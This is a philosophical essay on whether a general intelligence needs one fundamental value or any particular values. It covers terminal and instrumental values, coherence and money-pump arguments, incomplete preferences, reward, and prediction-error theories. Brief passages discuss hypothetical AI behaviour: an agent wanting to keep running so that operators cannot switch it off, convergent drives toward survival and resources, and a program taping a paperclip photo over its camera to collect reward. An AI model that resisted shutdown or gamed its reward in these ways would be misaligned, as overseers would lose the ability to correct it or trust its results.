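# Must a General Intelligence Have One Fundamental Value, or Any Particular Values?

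## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long disputed what a general intelligence must want, and more recently researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have too. A general intelligence is a mind, human or artificial, that can handle many kinds of problem. Some writers hold that such a mind must serve one fundamental value, such as a preference for the familiar, and that everything else it wants follows from that value. Others hold that ability and aims can vary independently, so a very capable mind might want almost anything.

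A mother wants her son to do well at school, a house with a garden, her weekly choir practice and an apology from her brother. She seems to want four things, but a theorist tells her that she wants only her own happiness. He says she helps her son because believing that he is doing well makes her happy. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a conversation with such a theorist. Somebody asks about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which would hardly make her happy. The theorist hesitates, then answers that the mother still valued that choice above the others.

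That answer changes the subject. The theorist first made a claim that could turn out false, that the mother ranks possible futures only by the state of mind she will have in them. If so, she would not care whether her son thrived or was secretly miserable, as long as she never found out, and she would be unlikely to die for him. In response to the truck case, the theorist claims only that she picked the option she favoured most, which is true of anyone who chooses anything and so tells us nothing about what she wants. The theorist has moved from a claim about value content, meaning what in particular an agent wants, to a claim about only the form that wanting takes. Many arguments for a single fundamental value make the same shift when they meet a counterexample.

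In *Of Self-love*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume describes philosophers who try by "philosophical chymistry" to turn every affection into self-love, and he blames their "love of simplicity". This diagnosis proves little by itself, since simple theories are sometimes true, and Hume allowed that surprising explanations often succeed in physics. His argument from hunger is better. Eating pleases a hungry person because she already has an appetite for food, so the pleasure cannot be what gave her the appetite. Similarly, he thought, praise pleases only people who are already vain. A person with no wants prior to self-love would have few pleasures to pursue out of self-love. This counts against self-love as the source of all wants, though some other single want might still be the source.

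The dispute contains three questions, and people often run them together:

1. Must a general intelligence have a single fundamental value, one thing it wants for its own sake and that all its other wants are supposed to serve?
2. If it has one, could somebody work out the content of its other values from that one?
3. Must a capable agent have any particular values, or any values at all?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not require answering yes to the others. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This AI has a single fundamental value, but that does not mean every intelligence must value counting sand. Every agent might need some concern for its own survival and some for accurate beliefs, without either being its single fundamental value. And a theorist might be right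 that a monk and a gambler both seek the familiar, but be unable to use this to explain why the monk seeks silence and the gambler seeks roulette.

### The terms

An *agent* is a system whose actions one can usefully explain by what it aims at and what it takes to be true. A chess program qualifies, because the most useful explanation of why it moved its queen is that it aims to win and had worked out that the queen was under attack. An agent need not be conscious. Every agent has aims by this definition, so the last part of the third question has to be about whether a highly capable system must be an agent at all. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek (2014) caution in *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on AI alignment, that the idea of an ultimate goal does not apply usefully to every AI, and that nobody knows how well it applies to living things.

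*Capability* is how well a system can reach goals across many situations. A program that can win at chess, plan a delivery route and find the fault in an engine is more capable than one that can only win at chess. Writers on this subject mostly use "intelligence" to mean the same thing. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and connecting means to ends, so a poisoner who plans well counts as intelligent. Some philosophers use "rational" in a richer sense that includes caring about the right things. If we included that in the meaning of "intelligence", we would settle the third question by definition and learn nothing about what a powerful machine would do.

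A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something it wants because it helps get something else. In Yudkowsky's example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Saving her life is a terminal value for him, and giving her penicillin is an instrumental one. If he came to think penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. English uses "want" for both kinds of value, which is one reason people lose track of the difference.

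A terminal value need not be absolute. The man would withhold the penicillin if saving his sister somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, and he would still have valued her life for its own sake. To keep such cases straight it helps to have a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that higher numbers match preferred outcomes. In the simple version of the example the function gives 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. (With the black hole in play, "sister lives and the Earth is gone" becomes an outcome of its own, with a very low number.) The agent also has beliefs about what each action would lead to. Say that with penicillin the sister has a 0.9 chance of living, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of the utility of the outcome times its probability given the action:

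EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the agent gives it. Now suppose the agent comes to believe the reverse, swapping the two sets of probabilities. The utility function stays the same, but the best action is now to withhold penicillin. Penicillin isn't in the utility function, so its value to the agent depended entirely on beliefs about cause and effect and disappeared when those beliefs changed.

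A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, while expected utility applies to actions. The theorist in the truck story moved from one to the other when he started with the outcomes the mother cared about and ended with the fact that her action ranked highest. A function that returns a single number also need not express a single value. Yudkowsky writes in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that it can contain any number of terms. One term might be for the sister's life, another for freedom and a third for music, and the function would still return one number for each outcome.

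The distinction between means and ends also shows what the second question demands. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a man wants chocolate. He can drive to a supermarket that has some, and he needs his keys to open the car, so he puts them in his pocket. Someone who knew only the facts about shops and cars and that he wanted chocolate could have predicted that he would want the keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out again. In a successful derivation, the fundamental value and the facts together yield the other wants, and those wants lapse when the facts stop supporting them. Merely claiming afterwards that the keys must somehow have served his want for chocolate is not a derivation.

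The same example shows that a long list of wants is not enough to refute the single-value theorist. Keys, car, journey and chocolate are four entries with only one terminal value among them. The wiki entry *terminal vs instrumental* explains that adding up the instrumental values in a chain of causes may count the same good several times. So the mother's four wants do not by themselves refute the theorist, but they would if some of them persisted after they stopped serving the one want he has named.

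JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek list survival, health, friendship, social status, love and curiosity among human terminal values, and say these evolved because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. But people do not aim to spread their genes. A couple who decide not to have children do not stop caring for each other as a result. Their affection may come from natural selection without being, in their minds, a means to anything selection favours. So a single historical origin is weak evidence that a single value motivates people now.

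### Money and survival

The same thing can be terminal for one agent and instrumental for another, as money is. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is at first no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people want it for what it will buy. Some of them then come to want to possess it more than to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things money buys fade. If a traveller and a miser were stranded on an island where neither could ever spend money again, the traveller would burn his banknotes to light a fire, while the miser would bury his to keep anyone from finding them.

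Mill concluded that people desire nothing except happiness. To account for the miser, he said that money had begun as a means to the man's happiness and had become part of it. In the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called Mill's admissions about money and virtue a "naked and glaring contradiction" of the claim that people desire only pleasure. Moore is right if happiness means pleasure, because money is not a pleasure. The contradiction disappears if happiness means all the things a person wants for their own sake, but then "happiness" names a list, and naming the list does not reduce it to one item.

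Human beings seem to value staying alive at least partly for its own sake. Bostrom points out that designers could build an artificial agent that places no such value on its survival, and that this agent would often protect itself anyway, because it can do more towards a future goal if it still exists. If the agent could make an exact copy of itself that would finish the work just as well, the original would have little reason to avoid being switched off, whereas most people would take no comfort in knowing that a duplicate will carry on.

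*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals will want some of the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, a machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates the digits of pi share no terminal value, but more computers would help both. So finding that every capable agent wants the same thing doesn't show that it is a universal terminal value, because they may all want it only as a means.

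### Where the dispute comes from

Besides rejecting the reduction to self-love, Hume called reason the "slave of the passions" in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), meaning that reason finds the means and does not set the ends. Bostrom drew on him for the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) took a more practical approach. It replied to people who kept bringing him the one simple goal they thought would make a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) turn out well. One proposal was that the machine should maximise complexity. When asked what would then happen to a mother's love for her child, its defenders answered that the relationship is complex, so the machine would encourage it. Yudkowsky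 objected that a machine really searching for complexity would look for something more complex still. He also noticed that anyone who recommends complexity because it would protect parental love has shown that parental love is what they value. By contrast, the alignment researcher Gordon Worley has proposed grounding human values in the minimisation of prediction error, so that familiar things feel good because they are easy to predict.

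### What alignment has at stake

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. If every capable system had to share one known value, developers would know a new system's deepest aim before examining it. If capability and goals are independent, they have to learn each system's goals separately, because intelligence alone doesn't reveal a final goal. That is harder, but Bostrom names several things an observer could still rely on: what the designers meant to build, if they were competent; the motives of the human original, if the system is a copy of a human brain; and the means that almost any goal would require.

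The philosopher William Ratoff has argued that it is a mistake to treat goals and intellect as separate, because humans act to minimise prediction error and future general AIs are likely to do the same. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) disputes this, and argues that the danger is that agents can have arbitrary goals, almost none of which would lead to friendly behaviour. However, the proportion of possible goals that are bad does not tell us how often builders would actually give an AI a bad one. A value shared by every general intelligence could also be dangerous. If every capable machine wanted above all to keep running, its aim would be easy to predict, but its operators would have trouble switching it off.

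Developers must also decide what the machine should care about. If human values all came from one source, developers might hope to state that source and let the machine work out the rest. The wiki entry *complexity of value* presents the opposite thesis, that normativity, or what one ought to do, has no simple core. It contrasts this with finding out what is true, which does seem to have a core, since humans evolved to solve the problems of hunter-gatherers and went on to understand general relativity. If values have no similar core, a system's good behavior in the situations it was trained on gives much less assurance that it will behave well in very different ones. Leaving out a value could also be harmful. *Fake Utility Functions* cites Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which machines give people everything they want except control over their own lives.

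In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) question whether present systems can be aligned to human values at all, and observe that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model in advance. This problem helps show the appeal of a single fundamental value, since developers who had one and could derive the other values from it would have much less need for such a list.

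## What it means for one value to govern, and whether consistent choice requires it

Somebody who claims that one value governs a mind could mean any of four things:

- The agent's preferences fit one utility function, so a single set of numbers reproduces its choices.
- The agent runs on one score, or its builders trained it on one.
- The agent wants only one thing for its own sake.
- Nothing can be an agent at all unless it has that particular value.

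Several of these claims can be true of the same machine, so it is easy to mistake one for another. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its builders trained it on one score, the result of each game, and its play roughly fits a utility function that gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The philosopher Steve Petersen points out in *Machines learning values* (2020) that it learned to value its queen above its knights but would give up the queen to win. So the queen has only instrumental value for it, and winning is its one terminal value. But many other agents don't value winning at chess, so the last claim on the list is false even in this case.

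A thermostat set to 20°C also responds to one number, the gap between its setting and the temperature it measures. Its behaviour fits a utility function that falls as the room moves away from 20°C. It is more doubtful that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops below 20°C, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder. An agent that wanted 20°C and could learn what its switch now did would stop turning it on. The rewired thermostat's behaviour fits a utility function that favours cold, so the fit depends on the wiring.

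Suppose a woman has promised to spend August looking after her father but would much rather be at the seaside. She wants both to keep her promise and to rest, each for its own sake, so she has two terminal values. Nobody trained her to maximize a score, though her brain might still compute one. If she trades duty against comfort at a steady rate, one utility function could describe her choices. If she cannot rank the two summers, no utility function does. Philosophers call a value that something must have in order to be an agent a constitutive aim. She and AlphaZero would both need to have it, so it could not be duty, comfort or checkmate.

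### The argument from consistency

Some writers on AI argue that every sufficiently capable agent will act as if it had a utility function, because an agent that did not would keep throwing away things it cares about. The mathematics behind this comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

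- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats B when A is likely enough, and loses to B when C is likely enough.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it still does when somebody mixes each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

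For any agent that satisfies all four, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome ω a number, such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(ω) × *u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω) × *u*(ω)

The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Suppose a man prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home. We give the concert 1 and the evening at home 0, then find the gamble between those two that he likes exactly as much as seeing the film for sure. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of the concert, the film gets 0.7. Independence then guarantees that averaging such numbers, weighted by probability, ranks every other lottery in the order he prefers. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all the numbers by 5 and adding 12 would describe the same preferences.

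The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to satisfy the axioms, so writers use *money pumps* to argue that it will. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay one unit of money for each improvement. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C for A and one unit, then B for C and one unit, then A for B and one unit. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new item. It ends up with A again but only 7 units, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

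This agent never looks ahead. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that refusing one ends the trading. It can predict that if it holds B, it will pay to get A. The second trade therefore amounts to giving up C for A, which it does not want, so it refuses. It accepts only the first trade and finishes with C and 9 units, which it prefers to A and 10. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accordingly sets a harder test in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A pump counts only if it makes an otherwise rational agent pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew beforehand what decisions it would face. He argues that pumps meeting this test exist for each of the four axioms.

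Suppose he is right about all of them. An agent could still satisfy every axiom and have more than one terminal value. Take a man whose utility function is

U = 2 × truth + 1 × friendship

Suppose a man values both truth and friendship, and gives truth twice the weight. A friend shows him her dull novel. A frank verdict scores 3 for truth and 1 for friendship, for a weighted total of 7. Flattery scores 0 and 4, for a total of 4, so he decides to be frank. Then he thinks of a kinder way to give the same verdict, which scores 3 and 2, for a total of 8. He chooses it even though it is no more truthful. He values truth and friendship each for its own sake, not merely as a means to the other. He still can't be money-pumped, because he ranks all his options by their totals and so his preferences can't form a cycle. His choices are consistent because he has a single utility function, even though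 it contains two terminal values.

Calling the weighted sum the man's one value would only give a name to a list, as Mill's "happiness" does. The list here is truth, friendship and the rate at which he trades one for the other.

The conclusion is also weak because outcomes in the theorem can be whole histories, as they are in Levine's version. Then even the agent who paid three units to get A back fits a utility function, one that gives high numbers to histories with a lot of swapping. If we allow any function over any histories, "it maximises utility" is true of whatever an agent does, like the claim that the mother in the truck story chose what she favoured most. Learning that an agent maximises utility is informative only if we restrict which features of a history can affect its utility, and the theorem doesn't restrict them.

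### Agents that leave some options unranked

Not everyone accepts completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. Doubts about completeness are also central to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's attack on the whole consistency argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems that AI writers usually cite and found none that proves their claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing something it considers worse. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, contains no claim about such losses.

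Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But if she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out. Having to choose does not show that she is indifferent, since she may pick arbitrarily. People who compare answers for AI training usually have to name a winner, so their gaps don't appear in the data, a problem that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes. Tests like the extra dollar reveal a gap only under certain conditions, which Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens work out in *Small amendment arguments* (2025).

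We can picture a gap as several utility functions ranking the options differently. Suppose the woman with the sick father has two, one that counts duty double and one that counts comfort double. Staying with him scores 3 for duty and 0 for comfort, and the seaside scores 0 and 3. The first function gives 6 to staying and 3 to the seaside, and the second gives 3 and 6. She prefers one summer to another only if both functions rank it higher, so she has no preference. If a better hotel raises the seaside's comfort to 3.2, the first function still ranks staying higher, 6 to 3.2, and the second still ranks the seaside higher, 6.4 to 3. No single utility function can represent her preferences, because she prefers the better hotel to the original one but has no preference between either and staying.

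Thornley considers a money pump, suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang, that might exploit someone with gaps in her preferences. She starts with the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album in exchange for both, and since she has no preference, she might accept. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. Again she has no preference and might accept. She would then have only the egg, when she could have kept the egg and the dollar.

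However, her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley proposes that she follow a rule of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg and a dollar when she took the album. The egg alone is worse than that, so under the rule, she keeps the album. She loses nothing by following the rule, since she did not prefer the egg to the album.

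The rule blocks the pumps without ever making her act against a preference, provided her preferences are transitive and she can foresee her later options and choices. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because she prefers A to B, and leaves her with C. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers A to C, so both later options are worse than A. With foresight, she would have kept A.

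This also weakens the other money-pump arguments. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, as Thornley notes, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps would have reason to get rid of them. They treat such an agent as a committee, and their example is two people, John and David, who share one pizza. Three times somebody offers to replace it with another pizza chosen at random, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for the five toppings are:

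| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sign a contract beforehand under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni where they would have got mushroom. If this happens one time in ten, each of them gains 0.1 on average. When both give up their vetoes, the pair ranks all five toppings, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps in their preferences will tend to complete them in this way.

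*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges weak points in its argument. Its committee members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign contracts, and if the two members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that suits both. Thornley replied in a comment that it considers only one way of choosing with gaps in preferences, a short-sighted veto. He agrees that this policy leads to avoidable losses, but says an agent can follow a better one without filling its gaps.

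Sami Petersen worked out such a policy in detail in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent looks at whole plans and discards any plan that is worse than another by its own preferences. It may follow any of the rest, provided it does not switch to something worse than what it passed up earlier. He proves that this agent avoids sure losses even when chance affects what happens. He also addresses the worry that after enough choices the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete. He imagines a mule that cannot compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. An observer can now predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way and has not come to prefer hay. For agents that meet options they had never thought of, he proves limits on how far the gaps in their preferences can close. In the discussion of the paper, a critic objected that the agent still completes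 its preferences, only it does so when it picks its plan. The critic is partly right, since a single run of behaviour will often look like that of an agent with complete preferences. But the mule could have picked the plan that led to water, and a utility function that strictly favoured hay would wrongly rule that out.

Thornley seems right that an agent can avoid sure loss without having one utility function. Seamus Bradley reaches a similar view in *Pick the sugar*, using the example of a person who cannot compare a scuba holiday with a safari. Philosophers have not settled the question, though. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Harvey Lederman presents a puzzle about gambles for someone who loves marbles and matchsticks in quite different ways, and asks whether it shows that rational preferences must be complete. The answer matters little to whether an agent must have one fundamental value,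 because a single ranking can combine several values. If Wentworth and Lorell were right, John and David would end up with one ranking, but it would still reflect two people's tastes. Similarly, if tests like those in *Utility Engineering* (2025) found a perfectly consistent language model, it might still care about many things.

### One reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect more. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of such a number. "Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further and argues that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only food, for instance, still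 has to see, climb, and remember where it buried its nuts. If this is right, maximising one score can produce many abilities. But the argument would work equally well for a robot that seeks only clean kitchens, so it does not show that every intelligence must maximise the same score.

A single reward also cannot express certain tasks if it depends only on the agent's present situation and action, as David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021. For example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its owner does not mind which way it turns, as long as it turns the same way both times. Let left and right earn *a* and *b* in the first room, and *c* and *d* in the second. The two acceptable routes earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable routes cannot both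 earn more than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the robot's situation in the second room includes a record of its first turn, because the owner can then reward matching turns.

So whether the hypothesis is true depends on what it assumes about goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues, sets out to state those assumptions completely. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), approaches the same hypothesis by extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to sequences of choices. One of the assumptions is that any two outcomes can be ranked, since totals of reward are numbers and any two numbers can be ranked. The woman who cannot rank her two summers therefore has goals that no reward expresses.

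Where a reward does fit, it may add up several things, as a utility function can, and the agent may end up wanting something other than the reward. Bostrom treats the reward as the one final value of a reinforcement learner, so that everything it learns concerns means. Levine disagrees, because a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own aim, especially when its surroundings differ from those in training. He cites experiments by Langosco and colleagues. Steve Petersen describes a case in which it is unclear what the reward stands for. A program gets reward when its camera shows large piles of paperclips, so it tapes a photograph of paperclips over the lens. Every pile in view during training was real, so the score could have stood for paperclips or for pictures of them, and knowing the score exactly would not tell us which the program wanted.

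### Drifting towards one value, or blending many into one

Agents may start with many values and tend to end with few, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Value systematization*. He uses the term for the process in which an agent learns to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest example is the utilitarian, who begins with much the same moral feelings as anyone else and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Just as scientists trade simplicity against fit with the data, an agent that systematizes its values trades simplicity against keeping the values it has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

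He thinks this could happen in AI systems because training favours simple solutions. A system that had learned to value curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world and treat those as cases of it. A system that had learned obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting.

Ngo also gives reasons why the process might stop early. Utilitarians have to accept conclusions that most people find repugnant, and most people prefer to keep their older values. People have a strong urge to systematize their morality but little urge to systematize other preferences, such as their taste in food. Neural networks have more capacity than brains, so they may have less need to simplify. Ngo also describes an opposite process, which he calls concretization. If a system that values resources in general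 is trained further where money is the only resource, it may come to value only money. He presented all this as a sketch, and at the time he knew of no AI system that had reorganised even its beliefs so thoroughly. If he is right, his account gives some reason to expect advanced systems to have fewer values, but much less reason to expect each to have only one. It gives no reason to expect them all to have the same one, since in his examples the broad value depends on which narrow values the system began with.

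Steve Petersen reaches a single final value differently, by building it from many simple ones. He starts from a puzzle about learning. To learn, a system needs a standard by which it can recognize its mistakes. If it corrects a supposedly final value by some standard, that standard was its real final value. Petersen answers that a final value can be vague, and the agent can learn what it amounts to. Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, may have wanted happiness all along and only changed his mind about whether it lay in hoarding money.

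Petersen illustrates the blending with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two on ten objectives. Petersen invents a version with three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

An unweighted sum gives Columbia 20 and Harvard 19. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. The choice depends on the weights, and people in this position worry about getting them right. Petersen infers that some blends really are better for them than others, and that there is therefore a further, vague value, something like happiness, which the simple values together point to. He proposes giving an AI many simple rewards, such as for laughter, for people's reports that they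 are happy and for the absence of coercion, hoping it will look for the one value behind them. He calls such an agent "miktotelic", from Greek words for blended goals, and admits that nobody knows how to blend them.

Petersen's inference from the worry to a further value seems too quick. The Raiffas might have been trying to find out how much they cared about research compared with culture, and the answer could depend on those two cares alone, without any further value. Or they might have had a gap in their preferences. Even if Petersen is right, his single value gets its content from the simple ones, so nobody could derive the simple ones from it. A developer who wanted one value to avoid writing a list would still have to write the list first.

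### A principle of thought is not yet a value

Petersen also suggests that such an agent ultimately settles conflicts by coherence, the best overall fit among everything it believes and wants. He suspects that nothing could be intelligent without seeking it. He compares the task to planning seats at a wedding, where the planner scores how well each pair of guests gets on and looks for the arrangement with the highest total. The planner can use the same method at every wedding, but the result depends on who likes whom, which the method does not supply. Petersen accepts that agents, similarly, cannot seek only coherence, because they need existing wants, such as for food or for pictures of paperclips, before there is anything to make coherent.

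The same distinction applies to *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action as reducing a quantity based on surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to an event, so unlikely events have high surprisal. In Levine's account, an agent scores each plan by how surprising its results would be on average, minus the information the agent expects to gain. Surprise is measured against a *prior preference*, a fixed expectation that works as a goal because the agent acts to make it come true. For example, an agent that firmly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

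If this creature's prior preference gives warmth a probability of 0.99 and cold 0.01, being warm has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits and being cold about 6.6 bits. A second creature with the two probabilities reversed calculates in the same way but takes its coat off. Levine shows that minimizing the surprise term alone is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, with the logarithm of the prior preference as the utility, and that any bounded utility function over observations can be written in this form. The information term gives both creatures some reason to look around before acting, but no reason to prefer warmth. A theorist who wants the principle to provide an agent's values has to explain where the prior preference comes from, for example by arguing that agents come to prefer whatever they are used to.

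## Familiarity as the single objective

People tend to like things they have encountered many times, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. A bolder idea is that everything a mind wants comes down to a preference for the familiar. To test this, we can measure familiarity by surprisal, −log p(*o*), where p(*o*) is the probability a model assigned to an observation *o*. Lower surprisal means greater familiarity, and the unit is bits if the logarithm is base 2. An observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin has 1, and one of sixteen equally likely outcomes has 4. The surprisals of independent events add up, so heads followed by a one-in-sixteen draw has 5 bits.

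However, the probability p can be set in different ways. Suppose a sailor has drifted on a raft for three weeks with almost no food. Hunger is familiar to him if p reflects how often he has met something lately, because he has felt it every hour, or if p reflects how well he can predict something, because he knows he will be hungry tomorrow. (These two measures can differ, since he has watched thousands of waves and still cannot predict how high the next one will be.) But if p is a built-in prior, a fixed expectation of being fed, hunger is as surprising on the twenty-first day as on the first. A theorist who thinks the sailor wants what he has often met, or what he can predict, has to explain why he still wants food. The built-in prior explains this, but only because it already contains the expectation of food.

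### Worley's theory of human values

Gordon Worley offers a theory of this kind for humans. He starts from predictive coding, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and passes the errors on. He models the brain as a stack of control systems, each of which acts like a thermostat to keep its input close to a set point. Each system sends a positive signal up the stack when its error is small, a negative one when its error is large, and a neutral one when it has too little information. Worley thinks "good" and "bad" are our words for how these signals feel.

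Worley derives several feelings from this. For example, a woman who walks the same way to work every day can predict nearly everything she passes, so the walk feels good. As he puts it, "Familiar things feel good by definition". When the bakery on the corner closes, her predictions fail and she feels a loss. She can never predict her neighbour's moods, so she finds him creepy. When she notices a large error, she feels desire if she expects to reduce it by making something happen, and aversion if she expects to reduce it by preventing something. When some of her control systems send positive signals and others negative ones, her feelings are mixed.

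Worley believes the theory mainly because it is simple and fits a claim from Buddhist psychology that every sensation comes with a judgement of positive, negative or neutral. His own meditation seemed to him to confirm this claim. He admits that he may be telling just-so stories. Neither reason supports prediction in particular, because a control system that regulates blood sugar could also send signals that mean good or bad. The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that controllers might pass goals to one another without predicting anything.

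Critics also gave Worley examples of predictable things that are bad, such as solitary confinement, and unpredictable things that are good, such as children. He answered that some set points change slowly or never, so a prisoner's brain might keep "predicting" company however long he spends alone. He also suggested that one control system expects a certain number of errors and makes people restless when there are too few. Another critic replied that "prediction" usually means changing a model to fit the world, and that changing the world to fit a model is an intention. Worley was happy to talk about set points instead. This makes his theory easier to defend, but "familiar" no longer has its ordinary meaning, since a full stomach would count as familiar to the starving sailor.

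### From human beings to every intelligence

Worley's theory is about human values, and he even guesses that older parts of the brain stop people from becoming pure minimisers of prediction error. To extend the claim to every general intelligence, one would need an argument like this:

1. Every general intelligence predicts.
2. Errors correct its predictions.
3. So low error is good for it.
4. So everything else it wants serves low error.

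*Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* reports that William Ratoff holds a view close to this, but only about humans and the general AIs we are likely to build.

The argument's first step is sound, since a mind that can handle new problems usually has to work out what its actions would lead to. But it need not predict what it will see or hear. For example, a program can learn which of two corridors earns more reward without predicting what either looks like. It could predict the reward perfectly even if somebody hung new pictures there every night.

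The second step is true of anything still learning by prediction. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the model to give the actual word a higher probability. But developers often stop adjusting a model before they release it. The released model still makes predictions, but its errors no longer change it.

The third step does not follow. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts sun and it rains. She can use the error to improve her next forecast. She could also make fewer errors by moving to the Atacama desert, where it almost never rains, but correcting her forecasts gives her no reason to move. She would have a reason only if she also wanted to be surprised as little as possible, and that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

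The same is true of machines. A designer who wants surprise to guide a machine's actions has to connect it to whatever selects them, and can make the machine either seek surprise or avoid it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes two agents that kept the same kind of statistical record of what they had seen but were trained with opposite rewards. One agent's reward for reaching a state *s* was log p(*s*), which favoured familiar states, and the other's was −log p(*s*), which favoured unfamiliar ones.

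A weaker version of the third step is usually true, since accurate predictions help an agent get what it wants. A chess player who can foresee her opponent's replies will win more games. But the fourth step requires that she want to win because winning lowers her prediction error, and in this example she values low error as a means to winning.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston connects surprise with action in another way, starting from the fact that a living thing survives only while its body stays within a narrow range of states. A fish is very likely to be in water and very unlikely to be lying on a beach. A fish that keeps its surprisal low, measured against what is normal for fish, therefore avoids many situations that would kill it. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, describe minimising surprise as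 the "overarching principle" of a framework for all brain function.

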